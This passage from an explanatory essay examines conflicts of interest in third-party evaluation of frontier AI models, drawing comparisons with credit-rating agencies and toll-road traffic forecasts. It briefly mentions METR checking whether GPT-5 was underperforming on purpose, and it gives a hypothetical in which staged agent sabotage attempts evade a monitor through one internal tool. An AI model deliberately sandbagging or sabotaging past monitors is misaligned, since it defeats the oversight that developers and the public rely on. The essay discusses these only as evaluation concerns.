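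That last result is the most persuasive part of the study, because any other change at S&P in 1974, such as in its staff or methods, would have had to affect mainly these bonds to explain it. The study doesn't establish which ratings were correct. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, too lenient when issuers did, or both.

A fifth of a grade is a modest effect, far smaller than the errors in rail forecasts, but it could matter a lot near a cut-off such as an AI developer's capability threshold. The assessor of a single AI model also has much less of a public record than the rating agencies had, and investors could check the agencies' record against later defaults.

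Charging the users instead doesn't remove the problem, because assessors may still favour whoever pays them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that people who rate companies for an investor lean towards that investor's position. The lean was weaker when the company being rated had more sophisticated investors, presumably because those investors were more likely to notice.

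### Who picks and funds AI assessors

AI developers mostly choose their own assessors. Each company that signed the White House accord, for example, is to hire its own external auditor. Companies also seem likely to choose their embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of staff. A 2026 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets out conditions for such arrangements. One is that companies "should rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent", which still leaves the choice to the companies.

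A company has good reasons to be selective about which assessors work alongside its engineers. It needs people who can keep secrets, understand the systems and get along with staff. But an assessor who is easy to work with may also be one who doesn't press concerns, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which quality the company chose them for.

Developers can offer assessors more than fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, the non-profit evaluation group, has said it takes no funding from the leading developers. It has accepted free access to models and free computing credits from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. This is much better than a fee in one respect, since nobody at METR earns more when a client is pleased, but it may leave the assessor more dependent. A forecaster who loses one toll-road company as a client can look for another,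 but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Anthropic model. An evaluation group that lost access to two or three developers' models would have little left to evaluate at the frontier, and its staff know this without being told.

Some assessors also sell products or services to the companies they assess. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) drew attention to firms such as Scale AI, which sold training data to developers and also published rankings of their models. Such a firm might design tests that suit its customers, but Bansal and Maini were more interested in a bias that can arise even when everyone behaves well. If the same people write the training examples and later grade the answers, they may favor models that have learned their preferences.

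Bansal and Maini tested this with AI models in place of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played a data company and answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and each company judged which response was better. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude, judging the same pairs, preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. The choice of judge therefore changed the result by almost 12 percentage points, although neither judge had been told to favour anyone. The effect in a real firm could be smaller, because human graders probably differ more among themselves than the outputs of a single model do. The experiment also used models from 2024. It still shows how a business tie could tilt a ranking even when the client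 applies no pressure and the assessor doesn't try to anticipate what the client wants.

Bansal and Maini suggested that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers. Such a statement would have helped in a case that came to light about three weeks later. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI had released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

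Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known who was paying. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set for its own checks.

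None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but that was a different version of the model using less computing power, so the gap has an innocent explanation. The arrangement still harmed readers, because for a month and a half they had no reason to ask whether the company with the top score had seen the test problems, and even an honest score is less useful when readers have to trust that it is honest.

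### The models that Britain did not test

A developer can also turn an assessor away. The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested leading models before their release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the institute would not get to test those models either.

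The companies may not have made this decision themselves, although it looks like two clients avoiding an examiner. Kelly cites the news site Politico, whose sources said the White House had asked both firms to hold the models back until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If the policy already applied in early September, it could explain Anthropic's first refusal too. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds that the companies did not object, and that Anthropic limited the institute's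 access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after the request.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change allows developers to give access but does not require them to.

The British government funds the institute, which makes it about as financially independent of AI developers as an assessor can be. It still lost access to several of the year's most important models within a few weeks, apparently for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Public funding protects an assessor's income, but while testing is voluntary, the assessor still needs the consent of the developer and, in this case, of the developer's government. A government that wants its own testers to go first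 also has its own interests as a client. It may worry about security, as the White House said it did, and it may also like having the only outside results.

### Too close to the companies, or too worried about AI

Critics accuse the non-profit assessors of two opposite biases. One is towards the AI companies. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing evaluation groups were too closely tied to the top developers. The other is towards finding danger, because of links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Its donors have spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe, and an assessor whose funders already believe that AI is dangerous may be inclined to confirm that belief.

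In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the money and careers behind the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that, for many of them, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the assessors, and staff move among all three. The few exceptions include the Center for Democracy and Technology. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the assessor Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities that funded the inspectors of oil companies.

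Personal ties have also drawn attention. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach involving OpenAI, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

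These replies are reasonable but incomplete. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and a rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a developer would leave assessors without much of the expertise they need. Curi reports no sign that the marriage affected the investigation. But METR sets itself a stricter test, which an assessor can fail without having done anything wrong. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

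METR's refusal of company money doesn't address Bak-Coleman's complaint, which is about money that reaches assessors through charities. He expects the reply that some donors have handed their stakes to charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He thinks this misses the point, because he objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. That makes his argument hard to refute but also limits it, since he maps connections without examining whether any assessment came out wrong. He built the chart of these connections largely with AI and invites readers to report mistakes in it.

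His oil analogy also implies that assessors will be too lenient, whereas the complaint about effective altruism implies that they will be too alarmist. These biases could cancel out or combine. For example, a report might conclude that AI in general is very dangerous but that the company under review is handling the danger responsibly. That would please a worried donor and suit a developer that markets itself on safety.

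Alternative assessors have interests of their own. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give the job to rivals who gain from finding fault. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out critical components, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. He may well be right, but his company could sell evaluations that fill that gap.

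Knowing who funds an assessor isn't enough to tell whether it is biased, or in which direction. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, but AI assessors with different funders usually run different tests. When one assessor sounds more worried than another, the difference may come from the tests.

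## Setting the assumptions and the test conditions

A client that has hired a strict assessor can still influence the result by supplying the assumptions. Traffic forecasters usually multiply a chain of inputs, so small changes to each one can change the forecast greatly. Suppose a consultant is forecasting daily traffic through a toll tunnel, and the client asks for a slightly more optimistic figure at every step.

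| Input | Consultant's best guess | 10% more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| People living in the area | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Car trips per person per day | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of trips that cross the river | 10% | 11% |
| Share of crossings for which the tunnel is quicker | 50% | 55% |
| Share of those drivers who will pay the toll | 40% | 44% |
| **Vehicles per day** | **40,000** | **64,420** |

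The forecast is now 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 times the original, although nobody has entered a false figure. The city may well grow to 1.1 million people, and a survey could easily put drivers' willingness to pay at 44%. A client who wanted a low figure, such as the owner of a competing bridge, could ask for 10% less at each step and get 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 times the original, or about 23,600 vehicles.

A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time is unlikely to object. Suppose the best guesses are right on average, their errors are independent, and a 10% increase is one standard deviation for each input (on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition). Each input's true value then has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the favourable figure. But independent errors partly cancel, so the forecast's standard deviation is only √5 times that of a single input, while the client has raised the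 forecast by five single-input standard deviations. The client's forecast is therefore 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above the best guess, and real traffic has only about a 1 in 80 chance of reaching it.

### The Clem7 tunnel

Brisbane's Clem Jones Tunnel (Clem7) opened in March 2010. The engineering company AECOM had forecast its traffic for RiverCity Motorway, a company that the builder Leighton and the bank ABN Amro had set up to build and run the tunnel. According to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012), investors read a forecast of about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening. Traffic averaged 24,000 vehicles a day over the first six months of tolling, and RiverCity was bankrupt by February 2011.

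The investors sued AECOM and RiverCity in 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016) records that AECOM's full traffic report contained a "base" forecast for shareholders and a more conservative "bank" forecast for lenders. The public share offer document included a summary letter from AECOM with only the base forecast. The investors argued that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its figures and had left out material information.

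Bacon's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* quotes emails from the case that show how the higher forecast became the only one investors saw. In November 2005 Peter Hicks, a Leighton manager who sat on RiverCity's board, told AECOM's modellers that he needed only the base case. Alan Broadbent, a transport planner at AECOM, wanted Hicks to have both cases. He warned colleagues that the "low" case was the most realistic and that the base case rested on more aggressive assumptions. In May 2006 Broadbent noticed that a graph of the low case had disappeared from a presentation to investors. One of the bankers replied that describing it would "only serve to confuse the investors", whose returns had been calculated from the base case. According to Broadbent's notes on the presentation, the audience saw only the base case, with no mention that it was aggressive.

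In July 2006 another AECOM modeller, Denis Johnston, wrote that the sponsors had driven AECOM's forecasters "to the very edge on every possible factor" and had pushed the assumptions as far in their own favour as they could while keeping them "still in the plausible range". This is the method in the table above. Johnston also explained why the sponsors had little reason to hold back. If their bid failed, they would lose what they had spent on it, but if it succeeded, they could present the forecast as the work of experts and pass the risk to shareholders.

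These emails are good evidence because they date from years before anyone sued, but they give mainly AECOM's side. Hicks had not given evidence when Bacon wrote. AECOM was also trying to make Leighton's and ABN Amro's successor companies share the cost, so evidence of pressure from sponsors was useful to it. Johnston himself thought that AECOM could have insisted on more cautious assumptions.

Pressure on the assumptions probably explains only part of the error. Bacon reports a forecast of 90,000 vehicles a day after six months and actual traffic of 27,000 a day after five, even though RiverCity had cut the car toll from a planned $4.28 to $2. To overshoot by that much, a forecaster would have to set each of five inputs about 27% too high, which seems implausible. The low case was also far above actual traffic. Business News Australia reported that RiverCity's receivers, in a separate action,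 alleged that AECOM had predicted demand from an hourly weekday-peak figure without adjusting for school holidays and other seasonal changes. If that is true, the mistake could have inflated both forecasts without any pressure from the client.

Both cases settled, so no court decided who was right. AECOM paid creditors US$197 million in October 2015, according to Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015). Bacon's figure of $280 million is probably the same sum in Australian dollars. The investors' case settled for A$121 million in 2016, a few months before a trial was due to start. Omni Bridgeway's *River City Motorway* notes that nobody admitted liability. The other terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the A$121 million AECOM paid.

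A second Brisbane toll road, Airport Link, led to a similar lawsuit against a different forecaster, the engineering firm Arup. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts* reports that Arup settled after its former lead traffic forecaster disowned the traffic models in court.

### What an AI assessor may examine, and for how long

A developer that commissions an AI evaluation has fewer numbers to adjust than a toll-road sponsor but controls more of the conditions. It can decide which questions the assessor studies, which version of the model is tested and when the work has to end.

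Readers can easily overlook the narrow scope of a review. Anthropic expects to publish risk reports on its models every three to six months, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them. METR's review of the February 2026 report covered the section on automated research but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR states these limits openly, but someone who hears only that METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report could easily assume the review was much broader.

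The scope can also shrink after work begins. While METR was preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

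*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts an assessor's access to the model into three levels. With *black-box* access, the assessor can send the model questions and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. *White-box* access lets the assessor inspect the whole model and retrain it.

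An assessment's findings can depend heavily on which version of the model the assessor gets. If the commercial product refuses to help with a dangerous chemical, the model may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be hiding it. The difference matters because a criminal who got round the safeguards could use any knowledge they had hidden. The assessor can check for hidden knowledge by testing a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, or by reading the model's written reasoning.

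Time limits can have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues found that assessors' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor short of time may not be able to fix a faulty test or run a test more than once. For example, a model that breaks into a practice computer on one attempt in five will fail a single attempt 80% of the time, but succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second figure is a better measure of the danger because real attackers can keep trying.

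Developers have legitimate reasons for these limits. An assessor who works with several companies could carry technical knowledge from one to another, and wider access takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can address most of these concerns. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, which leaves much open to negotiation.

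Assessors also depend on developers to tell them about the test conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had AI tools read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Reading the reasoning is partly an independent check, whereas the checklist mostly gives METR specific statements to hold OpenAI to if they later prove false.

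### How much the set-up can change a score

The effort spent on elicitation can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, is an unusually clear example because ARC Prize has tested the same model under two set-ups. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them.

The Decoder reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI ran the model again with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the conversation grew too long. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize answered that a standard set-up without company-specific settings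 made comparisons fair.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the standard set-up the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the adapted one used OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts:

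| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the games the model solved in both set-ups, it was also about 3.7 times faster in the adapted one and used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9%. That figure is genuine and arguably the better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's software anyway, but the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels, which seems the right way to resolve the dispute. A reader who sees only one figure cannot tell that the other exists.

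ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous skills, but the same scores on a test that did would have serious consequences. If extra safeguards were required at 50%, as in the earlier example, accurate results from real tests could put this model on either side of the threshold. At medium effort in the standard set-up, its score of 38.6% would not trigger the safeguards. At high effort it would need them, and in the adapted set-up its score would be close to perfect.

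Cost doesn't always justify weak elicitation. At high effort, ARC Prize spent $40,705 on the standard test and $18,817 on the adapted one, partly because the model no longer had to redo its earlier work.

In July, OpenAI complained that testing a model without its normal tools understates what it can do. The same argument applies to safety tests, though a developer may be less keen to make it there. Readers can therefore compare the settings behind a company's advertised scores with those it used to test for danger. If the settings for the advertised scores are much more generous, the company should have to explain why.

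### Reporting the best of many scores

A developer can also leave the test alone, run it several times and report the result it likes best. Suppose that N versions of a model are equally good and that each score equals their true average μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest score is

E[max] = μ + a_N σ, where a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz.

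This is the same calculation as for the cheapest of five project estimates, but for the highest value instead of the lowest. φ and Φ are defined as before, and a₅ is again about 1.16. For ten versions, a₁₀ is about 1.54, and for 27 versions, a₂₇ is about 2.0. If the true average is 50% and single scores typically vary by three percentage points, the best of ten scores will average 54.6%.

The lowest of ten scores is just as far below the average, and it is more useful to a developer that hopes to stay under a danger threshold. A model with a true average of 52% would score below 50% on about a quarter of its runs, so ten runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one score below 50%.

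The versions usually differ in quality too, so the winner is probably better than average. If real differences in quality and test noise have the same standard deviation, half of the winner's expected lead is real and half is luck. Picking the best version to sell is ordinary product development, but publishing its winning score as if it came from a single test is misleading. A fresh test of the winner would give a fairer figure.

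Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, allowed this kind of selection. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked, without disclosing the policy. Meta had tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also used simulations and their own private entries to show that choosing the best-scoring version raises a company's ranking.

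The direction of the distortion is clearer than its size. A version with thousands of votes can't gain much from luck, because more votes reduce the noise in its score. But its developer may still learn which style of answer voters prefer, which could raise the model's ranking without making it more useful. Access to the votes and questions is valuable for the same reason. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers added such data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

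Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and the count of private versions doesn't depend on their motives. They had raised the matter with the site's operators in November 2024, and the next month the operators published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues believe the policy was partly a response to their questions, but they later saw signs that the differences had continued.

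The reasons for testing privately don't justify withdrawing a score after seeing it. Those reasons are sound enough that Singh and colleagues partly accept them, since developers need to try out unfinished models and the public has little use for the scores of products nobody can buy. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. With three equally good versions, the highest score would still be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, but readers who saw all three could allow for that.

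### Questions and answers near a threshold

When the evidence is people's opinions, the wording of the question is a test condition. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

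METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the staff survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would both have had to choose it, though a 49% chance is not "very low". Staff also read in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor problem and the coarse answer options a significant one.

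Five of the 16 employees at first chose a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction, and would have missed any of the other eleven employees who misread the question and gave too reassuring an answer.

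One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and its report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, fifteen employees were below 50% and one had not answered directly. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected the company to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

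METR still agreed with Anthropic that the chance of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because AI could dramatically speed up research that people still directed, long before it could replace a whole researcher.

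Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

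According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the report METR read in private was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator gave a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the speed-up roughly two instead of less than two.

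METR's wording is better because the estimate was too imprecise for a gap of 0.03 below the threshold to matter. If 1.97 had a standard error of only 0.1, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure was above two. A larger standard error would bring that chance closer to 50%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower the chance, and its public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's best guess. But the sentence gave readers a "no" on whether the company had crossed its own threshold, although the private report's answer was closer to "perhaps".

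METR again agreed with Anthropic about the danger itself. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this assessment, concluded from METR's newer findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR could make its August calculation only because Anthropic had shown it the private report, whereas readers of the public version had only the words "not yet" to go on.

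## Reviewing the draft and controlling what is published

The August risk report was Anthropic's own document, so the company could decide how much of it to publish. Clients often have similar control over reports that outside assessors write.

Suppose a developer hires an assessor to test the software that monitors its AI agents for sabotage. The assessor stages 50 attempts, and the software catches 46. The draft report concludes that the monitoring is "adequate for current models". It adds that all four missed attempts used the same internal tool, which most of the company's agents can reach. The developer is happy with the conclusion and leaves it alone, but can still change what readers learn from the report.

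| Power | What the developer does | What readers then believe |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Persuades the assessor to call the tool "an area for improvement" instead of "a serious gap" | The weakness is minor |
| Correction of facts | Shows that a logging fault spoiled two of the four misses, without checking the 46 catches for the same fault | The software catches 96% of attempts, not 92% |
| Redaction | Cuts the sentence about the tool | The four misses were unconnected bad luck |
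| Approval | Refuses to sign until the assessor drops the page about the tool | The assessor had no other concerns |
| Delay | Releases the report six months later, after giving its agents a newer model | The verdict covers the agents now in use |
| Non-publication | Shelves the report and publishes a better one about another system | The company's monitoring has no known gaps |

Most of these powers have good uses. A company's engineers will spot mistakes that an outsider makes, and a short delay lets them fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it. A right to comment does little harm if the assessor decides the final text. A right to approve the report is more dangerous, because an assessor who needs the company's approval may drop a secondary finding to keep the main one, and readers never learn about the bargain.

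### HS2

Britain's HS2 railway shows what a client can do by holding back an estimate. HS2 Ltd, a government-owned company, manages the project and estimates its cost for the Department for Transport. Although HS2 Ltd isn't an outside assessor, the department could choose when to reveal an unwelcome figure, as any client can.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in May 2020 that HS2 Ltd had told the department in October 2018 and again in March 2019 about serious problems. The committee found that the department's most senior official withheld this when she gave evidence in May 2019, even though members asked specifically about the timetable and budget. It also found that HS2 Ltd's annual report for 2018–19 gave an inaccurate picture of the programme. The public learned the scale of the problem in September 2019, when the government published a review by HS2 Ltd's chairman,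 Allan Cook. He put the cost at £72 billion to £78 billion in 2015 prices, 29% to 40% over the government's budget of £55.7 billion.

MPs were misinformed that May without anyone having to alter an estimate. Early warnings can be wrong, so a department has some reason to test a figure before announcing it. But officials could have told the committee that the budget was in doubt without giving a new number.

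Allegations about earlier years go further. Two former managers in HS2 Ltd's property department told journalists that the company knew its land budget was far too low while Parliament was still considering the bill for the first section of the line. They said they lost their jobs after objecting. HS2 Ltd denied misleading Parliament. The committee's findings about 2018 and 2019 don't prove these allegations.

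In a separate dispute, the government published a rating of HS2 but withheld a review of the project. The Major Projects Authority, a Cabinet Office body that checked large government projects, reviewed HS2 in November 2011. It later rated the project "amber/red", meaning that successful delivery was in doubt, and published the rating. In June 2013 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom-of-information laws, ordered the government to release the 2011 review. The transport secretary vetoed the order in January 2014, arguing that reviewers need to be able to speak frankly. MPs knew the rating when they voted on the bill that April, but they couldn't read the review.

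### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

AI developers have promised their assessors more freedom than that. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks with assessors.

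Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded assessors would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets without affecting the report. They had also discussed having company staff observe the assessors at work, which could affect what the assessors find, because an engineer may be less frank in front of a colleague.

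*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its work with assessors. It said that those it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, while firms new to its models need its approval for their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that assessors can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

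Reuters's anonymous sources were describing bargaining positions, which may differ from what the parties signed. The companies' replies are better evidence of the terms. Anthropic confirmed that it holds an approval right over new assessors, who probably have the least power to resist its requests. The effect of OpenAI's terms depends on what counts as a large cut, since the developer in the example above removed only one sentence, but it was the most important one in the report. Some developers may have agreed to more generous terms. Reuters saw a contract that, by Stan's account, stated that companies already using it let assessors publish confidential details without the company's consent.

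Amodei's promise was about key findings. A company can keep that promise and still remove most of the evidence behind them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had roughly that outcome. According to Bot Mutiny, METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the team's access as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace.

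METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and saw data on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

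As usual, METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny lists METR's results:

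| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

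Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The cuts included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

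Anthropic did not use its redaction right to block an unwelcome headline figure. In August it had told the public that the speed-up was below a factor of two, and three months later METR published an estimate of about two. But METR chose that figure after seeing evidence that its readers could not see, and the public evidence doesn't let readers choose confidently within a range of 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from Anthropic having barely sped up to it making almost three years of its earlier progress in one year.

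The redactions matter even more for METR's outlook for the next year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time. A legislator deciding whether to act might care most about this finding, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

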